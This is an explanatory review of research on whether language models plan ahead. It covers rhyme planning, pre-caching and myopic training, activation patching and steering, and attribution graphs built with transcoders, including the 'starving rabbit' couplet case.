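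Hanna and Ameisen also argue from the words before the animal. In one story, Mia and her father are polishing their car when "a small, curious fox" runs into the garage. Many animals are small and curious, so these words don't prepare for "fox" the way "an" prepares for "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen take this as a hint that backward planning is absent too. One example can't settle the matter. Researchers could easily adapt the regeneration test for couplets by cutting each sentence just before the animal, hiding the opening of the story and counting how often the model still chose the same animal.

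A common cause explains all of this without assuming that the model plans. The first sentence of the story shapes both the hidden state at the end of the prompt and the later choice of animal. The state and the choice are therefore correlated, so a probe can predict the animal from the state even if the model never uses that state to choose the animal.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Some information in earlier hidden states helps with later tokens, or attention would be useless. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) sets out two explanations for how it gets there. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something irrelevant to the next token because it may be useful later. Under *breadcrumbs*, the model computes what is best for the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

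The prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" could be a case of breadcrumbs. The best reason to predict "New" next is that the Garden is in New York. If a model represents New York to predict "New", that representation also makes "York" readable one token early, without any extra computation for "York".

The two explanations make different predictions about training. For every position in a document, the model predicts the next token and incurs a loss, which is higher the less probability it gave to the correct token. Training works out how a small change to each weight would affect the total loss and moves the weights in the direction that reduces it. This direction comes from the *gradient*. Because later positions attend to earlier ones, the computation at position i affects the loss at i and at every later position j:

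gradient of the total loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ (effect of the computation at i on the loss at j)

A text with three predictions has six such terms. Three are the effects of each position on its own prediction. The other three are the effects of position 1 on predictions 2 and 3, and of position 2 on prediction 3. Only these three reward a position for helping later ones and so encourage pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues trained models without the gradients that flow from later positions' losses back to earlier hidden states, which they call *myopic training*. Later positions can still attend to earlier hidden states and learn to use the information there, but training no longer adjusts the earlier computation to help them. If later positions only reuse features that were computed to predict the earlier tokens (breadcrumbs), a myopic model should do about as well as an ordinary one. The difference between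 their losses, the *myopia gap*, therefore measures how much the model gains from computing features specifically for later tokens (pre-caching).

### A task that requires preparation

To check that ordinary training can produce pre-caching at all, Wu and colleagues invented a task in which it pays. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The correct output is

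yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

The model only has to repeat its current number when the switch is off, but it needs the sines of the previous ten numbers when the switch is on. The sine of the current number never helps with the current output.

The models had two layers. An efficient solution is to compute sin(10xₙ) in the first layer at every position, so that later positions can use it, and to collect the ten stored values in the second layer. Without this preparation, the second layer has to collect ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once, which is much harder for a network of the same size. The next table gives the loss for each kind of training, divided by p so that the rows are comparable. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

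| p | Chance that a stored sine is never needed | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models nearly solved the task, while the myopic ones did little better than always predicting zero, and no better at p = 1. Ordinary training led the model to compute and store sines even when nine out of ten would go unused.

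Linear probes found sin(10xₙ) in the ordinary models' hidden states after the first layer. This result is much more convincing than the probe results from the animal stories, because Wu and colleagues chose a quantity that a linear probe could not compute from x. Over the random numbers in the task, x and sin(10x) are almost uncorrelated, so a linear probe given only x would fail.

However, these models store an ingredient for a later answer rather than the answer itself. At position n, the model cannot determine whether the next switch will be on, and it doesn't need to predict this. Pre-caching can therefore involve very little lookahead, in the sense of information about which token will come.

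### How much do language models pre-cache?

Wu and colleagues then trained models with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter architecture on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3.8% for the correct token. The myopic model reached 3.40, or about 3.3%. A model that could not attend to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit that the ordinary model got from context, although its training had not rewarded earlier positions for helping later ones.

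The myopic model did better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where it could use all its capacity to predict the next token, but did worse as the text went on. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to optimize only its immediate next-token prediction, using earlier hidden states from the ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 below the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model was sacrificing very little accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models.

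Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, larger models lost more from myopic training. However, these models had already learned with the full gradient before Wu and colleagues trained them further on 10 million sequences. The comparison therefore shows how much a trained model loses when the reward for preparation disappears, which may differ from what it would have lost without that reward from the beginning. The sequences were also only 64 tokens long, too short to reward preparation for text a page ahead.

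A small myopia gap is compatible with planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it. A representation of "accountant" that leads a model to write "an" helps predict the next token, so myopic training would fully reward it. A model could therefore plan backward without ever pre-caching anything. A large gap would show that models do useful work in advance, but that work might be as general as the stored sines.

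### What later work changes

The 2024 study classifies everything that helps later tokens as either pre-caching or breadcrumbs. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add another possibility, which they call *circuit sharing*. A model uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature because it helps at one position, it will tend to compute that feature at others too, even where it doesn't help predict the next token. The feature can therefore appear at positions where training never rewarded the model for preparing for later tokens.

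The researchers prove that the gradient splits exactly into a part from the next prediction, a part from later predictions through a given hidden state (pre-caching), and a part that bypasses that hidden state (circuit sharing). To block circuit sharing, they trained models with one set of weights for the early positions and another for the rest. In two small artificial tasks, features that were useless for the next token were easier to read when the researchers allowed either circuit sharing or pre-caching than when they blocked both.

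Rofin and colleagues also studied a model that predicts legal moves in Othello. Some squares do not affect which moves are legal next, yet probes can partly read their contents from the model's hidden states. They estimated how much each part of the gradient contributed over training to making these irrelevant squares readable. The 95% interval was 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing and 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching. Both contributed, but circuit sharing probably contributed more. So even when a probe finds information that could not help with the next token, the model need not have learned to compute it there for later use.

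One of their artificial tasks makes the myopia gap harder to interpret. The model sees a series of random tokens and must then produce whichever token most often followed "A". To do this, each position has to record whether the token before it was "A", so that later positions can find the tokens that followed "A". Myopic models could not learn the task, because this record doesn't help to predict the next random token. But the record is about past tokens, so the myopia gap includes the performance lost when a model can't store this kind of information. A gap that grows with scale could mean that larger models depend more on such information.

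Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, return to whether preparing for later tokens makes a model worse at predicting the next one. They inserted an extra step after every token, so that one step stores information for later positions and the other makes the prediction. Later positions can attend to a prediction step only within a short window, after which the model discards it. This change reduced the loss at every model size tested, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, by 0.042 in the smallest model and 0.068 in the largest.

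Some of the improvement came from the extra step, so Monea and colleagues trained a comparison model that also had the extra step but used it for both storing and predicting. The model that separated the two jobs still did better, by 0.019 to 0.021 at every size. This suggests that storing and predicting compete in an ordinary model, which Wu and colleagues had found little sign of in GPT-2. But the advantage of separating them was small and did not grow with scale, while the benefit of the extra step grew from 0.021 in the smallest model to 0.048 in the largest.

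## What does changing a hidden state establish?

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, researchers change a hidden state while the model is running and check whether the output changes. The probe's accuracy cannot show this, because a probe leaves the model as it is.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the most common method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". An experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its hidden states. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, but replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved one before the remaining layers run. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the hidden state at that layer and position carried information about the landmark. Researchers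 usually repeat this at many layers and positions.

The swap can only locate information that differs between the two prompts. Both are in English and ask for a place, so it cannot show where the model represents the language or the kind of answer requested. To locate the language, an experimenter could patch from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead.

*Ablation* removes information without substituting a particular alternative. Zero ablation sets the chosen values to zero, and mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset. Both disturb everything the state contributed, including information as basic as the text being in English, so a drop in performance is harder to interpret than the result of a well-chosen swap.

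Steering adds a vector to the hidden state. To steer a model from "-ing" rhymes to "-ight" rhymes, Maar and colleagues average the hidden states at the end of many lines of each kind and take the difference:

s = m × (average state over "-ight" lines − average state over "-ing" lines)

Both averages come from the same layer and position. (The paper's formula has sums, but its text describes averages.) The experimenter adds s to the hidden state of a new "-ing" line. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to individual lines, but any other difference between the two sets, such as a topic more common in one set, remains in s.

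The multiplier m sets the size of the change. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 1) for "-ing" and (2, 5) for "-ight". The difference is (−2, 4), so m = 1 would move a typical "-ing" state to the "-ight" average. Maar and colleagues used m = 1.5, which moves it to (1, 7), past the "-ight" average by half the distance between the two averages. They found that slightly exaggerated vectors worked more consistently, perhaps because the extra length makes up for errors in the estimate.

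### Can change, needs, normally uses

Suppose a model rhymes "fright" with "night", and an experimenter copies one of its hidden states into a run on the same line ending in "fear" instead. If the model now writes an "-ight" word, the copied state was *sufficient* to produce that rhyme. To test whether the state is *necessary*, the experimenter keeps the "fright" line and overwrites the state with one from the "fear" run. If the "-ight" words disappear, the original state was necessary for the rhyme, at least when the experimenter changes nothing else.

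Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If a model has two copies of some information and either is enough, inserting one copy produces the behaviour, but removing one leaves it intact because the other remains. If the model needs two different pieces of information together, removing either breaks the behaviour, but inserting only one does not produce it.

Published claims often go further than either test supports. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of researchers who patch a set of components, see the behaviour change, and call that set *the* mechanism. The experiment identifies only one sufficient way to control the output, and there may be others.

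It is harder still to show that the model *normally uses* the state in this way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching along a single direction can succeed through a route that the model never takes. Suppose again that a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for one prompt and −1 for the other, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for both prompts, though later layers would respond if it changed. The states are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and neither number explains the model's behaviour. Now patch from the first state into the second along the diagonal, so that both numbers move together. The result is

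(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number changes from 0 to 1, which changes the output. The difference between the prompts came from the first number and the effect came from the second, though the result makes it look as if the diagonal carries the information.

A mean-difference vector avoids this problem, because subtracting one average from the other cancels any number that never varies. It can still push the model into an unusual state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that mean-difference patching and two other popular methods all produced states unlike those that arise naturally. This is harmless if the unusual part of the state doesn't affect later layers, but it can mislead researchers if that part activates pathways that ordinary text never activates and these happen to produce the expected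 answer.

To measure how often this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways did nothing on the ordinary test prompts but could respond to an intervention, and switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. An edited state's distance from its nearest natural neighbours did not reliably indicate this dependence. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", the edited states in successes that relied on a hidden pathway tended, if anything, to be closer to natural states than those in the other successes.

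A check further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen held every later neuron within the range it shows in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the effect survived. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% on subject-verb agreement for one method, an optimised search that Liu and Chen had barred from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. The check is unreliable when each neuron stays within its usual range but the combination is unnatural. Simple interventions therefore seem to rarely succeed through the wrong pathway, but Liu and Chen did not test rhyming.

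### Steering towards another rhyme

Maar and colleagues steered the same 23 models whose ordinary couplets they had tested, using the same ten rhyme families. They computed the vectors from 85 of the 105 opening lines in each family and tested them on the other 20. They steered between 20 pairs of families, such as from "-ing" to "-air". Each family was the starting rhyme in two pairs and the target in two others. Each model again wrote 50 second lines for every test line in each pair, for a total of 20,000 steered couplets per model.

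They added the vector at a single layer and a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. For each model and pair, they kept the layer and position that worked best. A model with 64 layers offers 128 such combinations, and picking the best one inflates the result somewhat, but this can hardly explain effects as large as those they found.

In most models, steered lines ended in the target rhyme family about as often as unsteered lines rhymed correctly. Steering did substantially worse only in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were already the worst at rhyming. Maar and colleagues show these rates in charts, but they give an exact count for a variant of the experiment on Gemma 2 9B. In that variant, they built the steering vector from two features found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks hidden states into simpler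 parts. Steering from "-eep" to "-ight" produced the target rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts.

The regeneration test, in which the model supplies a new last word without seeing the first line, was also applied to steered lines. The model produced the new rhyme for steered lines nearly as often as it produced the original rhyme for ordinary lines. In Gemma 3 27B, the two rates were close for individual rhyme families as well as on average.

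Steering at the last word worked in all the models, typically in the lower layers, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In those two models, it worked in the middle layers and was slightly less effective than steering at the last word. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information bypasses the newline, because later positions can still attend directly to the unsteered last word.

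To see when steering began to matter, one experiment compared the predictions of steered and unsteered versions of a model at each token of the second line of the same couplet. In one example, steering Gemma 3 27B from an "-ee" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme changed its most probable next word after the opening "Now" from "it" to "all", long before any rhyme was due. Both versions had read the same words, so the difference must have come through the altered state.

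Maar and colleagues traced part of this route in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. An attention block has several *heads*, each of which gathers information from other positions in its own way. The researchers steered at the newline in layer 27, looked for heads that picked up the added vector, and found that two stood out, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31. They then ran the model without steering but replaced these two heads' outputs with those from the steered run.

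The table shows results for four couplets, each at a point in the second line where steering changed the next word. The scores compare the first tokens of the two continuations, and a positive score favours the steered one.

| Unsteered continuation | Score, unsteered | Steered continuation | Score, steered | Score, two heads patched | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every trick | −2.6 | sun and rain | 5.48 | 4.61 | 89% |
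| in vain | −3.37 | quite sick | 4.77 | 1.47 | 59% |
| where true joy will sing | −14.5 | bathed in golden light | 3.39 | 2.06 | 93% |
| day and the night | −4.94 | the ages they sing | 0.93 | −1.07 | 66% |

The last column is the change produced by the two heads divided by the change produced by steering. For the first couplet this is (4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6), or 89%. In the fourth couplet, the heads accounted for most of the change, but the original word still scored higher.

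Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline, but they significantly affect the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end of the line. Four couplets are a small sample, and Maar and colleagues selected points where steering had a large effect. The percentages also measure how an artificial edit reaches the output, so finding out how much ordinary rhyming depends on the two heads would require ablating them in unsteered runs. A model that improvised could have such heads too, since it would need information from the first line whenever a rhyme was due.

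### Editing the prompt or editing a plan

Suppose the first line ends in "wing" and an experimenter adds an "-ight" vector at that word. The model may now process the line as if it had ended in a word like "night". An improvising model would then use the "-ight" sound at the end of that line to choose its rhyme. If the experimenter had typed "night" into the prompt instead, the new rhyme wouldn't be evidence of a plan, and it isn't obvious why editing the hidden state at the same word should provide stronger evidence.

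The patching results of Ma and Rui make this objection hard to dismiss. Several of their successful swaps at the last word were made at the earliest layers, where the state contains little more than the word itself and a small amount of context. They replaced "dark" with "night" at layer 0 (the first layer), "fright" with "fear" at layer 1 and "grief" with "pain" at layer 2.

Ma and Rui also replaced the last word's state at every layer at once. Since each pair of prompts differed only in that word, this is almost the same as typing the other word. The new rhyme appeared in 1% of second lines for the smallest Qwen3 model, 76% for the largest and 90% for Gemma-3-12B. These figures probably reflect how well each model rhymes more than whether it plans.

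Other controls rule out two simpler explanations. When Ma and Rui replaced the state with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, the new rhyme almost never appeared. The actual swap from "fright" to "fear" produced the new rhyme 96% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B, so general disruption cannot explain the effect. Maar and colleagues considered whether steering merely replaced a final token shared by all the words in a rhyme family. But most of the rhyming words were single tokens, and the results barely changed when they restricted the test to first lines ending in such words. These controls show that the effect is specific to the rhyme, but changing the prompt would also have a rhyme-specific effect.

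Steering also changes the words before the rhyme, which is the best reply to the objection that it affects only the choice of the last word. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". If steering had affected only the last word, the model would have kept the middle of the line and forced an "-ight" word onto the end. The regeneration rates suggest that the middle of the line changed in other cases too.

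This is good evidence that the rhyme in the first line influences the middle of the second. But it doesn't show whether steering changed a plan or the model's representation of the first line, because the model would also have written a different middle if the prompt had actually contained "night". If the model normally prepares for its rhymes, it will prepare for the new one after either change. We would therefore expect steered and ordinary regeneration rates to match closely even if steering worked by changing the representation of the first line.

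Even when steering changes the middle words of a line, those words may not prepare for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen-3 models at the end of the first line by suppressing the features for the original rhyme and boosting those for another. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming, and the middle of the second line changed too. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from both the steered and the original second line and had the steered model complete each one. It was equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both cases, so the new middle words had not made that rhyme more likely.

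Hanna and Ameisen's test is stricter than regeneration because it compares the new middle directly with the old one. But the steering stays on and pushes the model strongly towards the new rhyme whatever the middle contains, so the test may be less sensitive to slight preparation. The results for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models leaned towards preparation, but too weakly for Hanna and Ameisen to conclude that these models planned backward.

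Part of the disagreement is about definitions. By Maar and colleagues' standard, a model may be planning if it keeps the sound of "wing" available and uses it to choose its words. Someone who thinks planning requires the model to have already picked "sing" will want evidence about a word that the prompt doesn't determine.

The newline is a better place to look for such evidence because it has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from elsewhere. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature that responds to "-ight" words and also to the newline after the first line of an "-ight" couplet. It does not respond to the newline after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. If the newline's hidden state merely copied the sound of the preceding word, the feature should respond at both newlines. The model therefore seems to carry the sound forward when another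 rhyme is due, though it may not yet have chosen a word.

To test whether a model had chosen a particular word, Maar and colleagues tried to steer it between two rhyming words. They computed a vector at the newline from first lines that strongly suggested either "night" or "light", then applied it after a line ending in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so changing the perceived sound of the first line would not favour either of them. Steering changed the probability of a particular word by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B, less than when they steered between rhyme families. Even this result is ambiguous, because lines that suggest "night" are probably about darkness, so the vector may have changed the topic, which may in turn have favoured the word.

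Another test uses questions whose answers do not appear in the prompt. Maar and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys were left after 4 of 7 were lost, and began its answer with "Now there". Steering at the question mark towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of its responses and "1" in 58%. The verb might have caused the change of number, so they also added "is" to the prompt without steering, and the model never answered "1". The steering must therefore have affected the number by some route other than the verb.

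That control is more informative than another rhyme because the question contains no "3" for the experimenter to overwrite. The vector could still have altered how the model represented the 7 or the 4. The keys question was also an unusually favourable case. Over all the test questions with the answer 3, steering towards 1 produced "is" 9.4% of the time and "1" 9.0% of the time. Steering from 1 towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3, so steering can change the verb without changing the answer that is supposed to explain it.

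### When nothing changes

If an edit has no effect, the model may be getting the same information from somewhere else. Maar and colleagues prevented Gemma 3 27B from attending to the last word of the first line, to the newline, or to both. The model could still rhyme and prepare for its rhymes when they blocked only one, but not when they blocked both. An experimenter who tested only the newline could have concluded that it played no part.

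*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that methods that test one component at a time systematically miss causes when another component can produce the same effect. Both components may already be active, or a backup may become active only after the experimenter disables the main one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. The remaining 30% was large enough to detect, but anyone who took it as the original component's full contribution would have underestimated that contribution by more than two thirds.

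An intervention can also fail because of the method. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B with six residual-stream methods, including patching and steering vectors, but none produced the target word. The same steering procedure could change the answer to a factual question from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39%, so the procedure itself worked.

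Jacopin then used features from a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that approximates the model's feed-forward blocks. Suppressing the features for one rhyme and injecting one for another raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, so the model had been steerable all along. The edit worked only at the last token before the rhyme, where a model without lookahead would also select its word. The same edit had no effect at the newline. In a July 2026 revision, Jacopin withdrew the broader claim that transcoders are necessary and kept only the comparison with the six methods.

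An edit may also be too weak. In Jacopin's factual questions, the network cancelled small changes within one or two layers, and an edit had to be about 1.2 times as large as the difference between the two states to have a lasting effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also reports that different metrics for scoring the output and different ways of corrupting the prompt can lead to different conclusions.

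A null result is more convincing if the same method succeeds on another task in the same model, as Jacopin's did, and if the experimenter has tried a range of layers and edit strengths. It also helps to edit every position that might hold a copy of the information. But in a couplet those positions include the rhyme word, and replacing more of the first line's states brings the experiment closer to giving the model a different first line.

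## What does an attribution graph add?

Probes and steering vectors test only properties and positions that the experimenter has chosen in advance, such as a rhyme sound at the line break. An attribution graph starts from a word the model wrote and traces back to whatever contributed to it, so it can reveal a mechanism that nobody had proposed. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation when they traced a rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the graph showed features for two possible rhyme words active at the line break.

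Researchers compute the graph on a substitute for the model because the model's own parts are too hard to interpret. How much they can prove with the graph depends on how they build the substitute.

### Replacing the feed-forward layers

A single neuron in a feed-forward block typically responds to several unrelated things, so tracing an output back to neurons explains little. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda replaced these blocks with *transcoders*. A transcoder receives the same input as the block and learns to produce the same output, but through a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at once. Hanna and Ameisen write it as

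z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

imitated output = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the block's input, and f leaves most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. An active feature adds its column of W_dec to the output, scaled by its activation. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens its column makes more likely.

A sparse autoencoder also yields features, but it reconstructs its own input, so it can identify the concepts present at one point in the network. A transcoder instead approximates a block's output from the block's input, which lets researchers calculate how much one feature contributes to another later in the network.

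Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version. A feature reads from one layer and can write to the imitated output of that layer and every later one:

imitated output of block ℓ = Σₖ≤ℓ W_dec(k → ℓ) a(k)

Here a(k) holds the activations of the features that read from layer k. Models often strengthen the same concept over several consecutive layers, and one cross-layer feature can represent all of those steps. In one comparison, this shortened the average input-to-output path from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

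Training penalises a cross-layer transcoder for imitating the feed-forward blocks inaccurately and for too much feature activity. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it missed roughly a fifth of what the feed-forward blocks produce.

### Making the substitute exact for one prompt

These errors compound when transcoders replace every block at once. In a smaller, 18-layer research model, the most probable next token stayed the same after the replacement on only 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, and the original model was right on them but less than 80% confident.

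Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate substitute for each prompt. At every layer and position, they record the difference between the block's true output and the transcoder's imitation, and add it back as an *error term*. They also freeze the attention patterns, so each position reads from the others with the same weights as in the original run, and freeze the scaling factors that normalise the network's hidden states. The substitute then reproduces the model's output exactly on that prompt.

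The match is true by construction, much as accounts always balance if they include a line for unexplained differences. It is no evidence that the features are the right ones. But freezing does make the arithmetic simple, because the only step left that isn't linear is each feature's own activation function. The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is then

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

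The weight of the edge from s to t is the sum over every path between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its total input. In an invented example, a feature for saying "rabbit" receives 3.0 from the line break, 1.5 from the word "starving", 1.0 from error terms and −0.5 from elsewhere. The line break then supplies 60% of the total input of 5.0.

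Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it by scoring each feature's influence on the output along all paths. If A supplies 40% of the input to B, and B supplies half of the input to the output, the path through B gives A an influence of 20%. Removing the low-scoring features typically eliminates about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%.

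A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers sort related features by hand into groups called supernodes, such as all the features for "rabbit", and draw a simpler diagram of those. The diagrams in published papers therefore depend on human judgement about which features belong together and which paths matter. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the grouping.

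### The starving rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Under greedy decoding, the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The first graph traced the word "rabbit". At "it", features for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et" were active. These fed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, before the second line began. The newline features then fed features at the end of the second line that promote saying "rabbit". An improvising model would instead combine features for the rhyme and for the meaning just before the last word. Other features in the graph promoted parts of the sound, such as the "ab" that "grab" and "rabbit" share.

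They then computed a second graph, for the word "like", and the same "rabbit" features at the newline appeared in it. These features promoted a group of features that are typically active before comparisons such as "like a", which in turn promoted "like". If the graph is right, the model wrote a comparison partly because it was heading for "rabbit". In Hanna and Ameisen's terms, the first graph suggests forward planning and the second suggests backward planning.

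To test both graphs, Lindsey and colleagues edited features in Claude itself. They fixed their labels and groupings before they measured the results.

| In the graph | Edit in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newline features for "rabbit" and "habit" promote the last word | Suppress planned words or rhyme sounds, or inject others | The probabilities of the last word changed strongly |
| These features are active only at the newline | Suppress both words and inject "green", at one token after another | Only the edit at the newline had an effect |
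| "Rabbit" features promote "like" | Suppress "rabbit" | The words leading up to the ending changed to suit "habit" |

The suppression results are the most persuasive because the "rabbit" features were active without any intervention. Suppressing them changed both the ending and the words before it, as planning in the full sense predicts. The model also had a second candidate available and wrote a line to fit that one instead.

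Some agreement between a graph and an edit doesn't confirm the graph, because the editing method guarantees it. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the experimenters apply each edit over a range of layers and hold the activations in that range at their edited values. Nothing within the range can interfere with the edit's direct effects on other features, so those effects automatically match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that validation is trivial in such cases, and they give most weight to changes in the model's output. The overall claim about "rabbit" therefore has better support than any single arrow in the graph.

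The test of location may also have a weakness. Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention patterns during their edits. If the poem experiment did the same, an edit could affect the last word only from positions that the model attended to in the original run, directly or through other positions. The lack of any effect elsewhere would then partly reflect the original attention patterns.

### Injecting a word into other poems

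To test how well the result generalized, Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in a random sample of 25 poems. The second line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the original second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

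Neither new ending rhymes with "light". This helps address a problem with steering between rhyme sounds, where the edit may only change how the model reads the first line. If injecting "green" had made the model read the first line as ending in "green", we would expect a rhyme such as "seen". The model instead wrote "green", so the edit seems to have supplied the ending directly.

The injected feature might still have worked as a topic. The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts, not only in plans. In one published example, injecting "rabbit" produced a line that ended in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the idea of the animal as well as the word. But a topic alone wouldn't explain why the word so often came last. The newline features seem to be specifically connected to the end of the line.

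The words before the injected ending vary in how well they prepare for it. "Upon the meadow's verdant" leads naturally to "green", but hardly anyone would guess the last word of "who tried to be helpful and green", which the model wrote in a poem about a bot named Claude. The 70% figure is the share of cases in which the injected word appeared at the end, so it measures forward control and gives little information about how often the model prepared for that word. The regeneration test would be a good way to measure that.

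The 70% also doesn't measure how often Claude plans, because the experimenters supplied those words, and a model could respond to an injected word without normally choosing one so early. Without such injections, Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that they may have found none in the rest because the transcoder lacks features for the planned words or because the model doesn't always plan.

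### What a graph can leave out

Even with thirty million features, a transcoder has none for some concepts and splits others among many. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues similarly describe models that predict a rhyme for "bent" with features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es", alongside dedicated "-ent" features. They could not tell whether the models really combine these rough cues or whether the transcoder had split a single representation.

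Rhyme may suit this method unusually well. Jacopin searched small open models for similar groups of features in code and cooking and did not find them. Jacopin attributes this to poems and nursery rhymes being common enough in the training text for the models to learn features specific to them. The models may still plan when they write code or recipes, but in a form that the transcoders don't separate into distinct features. Lookahead could therefore seem rarer outside poetry than it is.

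Freezing attention leaves a different kind of gap. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt". Claude completes it with "Sally", and the graph shows that the information came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to it. Similarly, the graph for the couplet traces "rabbit" to the newline but doesn't show why later positions attended to the newline.

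A later method fills in some of this. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split each attention score, the number that determines how strongly one position reads from another, into contributions from pairs of features:

attention score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (interaction of feature i at the reading position with feature j at the position it reads) + remaining terms

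For "Aunt Sally", important pairs included features at "Sally" for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the calculation of where to attend, the model predicted generic names for an aunt instead. However, the method uses sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders, so effects that pass through feed-forward blocks are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the exact prompt.

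The error terms also limit the graph. They feed into other nodes, but nothing feeds into them, so a trace that reaches an error term stops there. In one malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the source of the model's refusal.

Accurate imitation wouldn't remove the problem, because two different procedures can give the same result. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which all put a list in order but take different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this happening in a small logical model whose true workings the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same behaviour.

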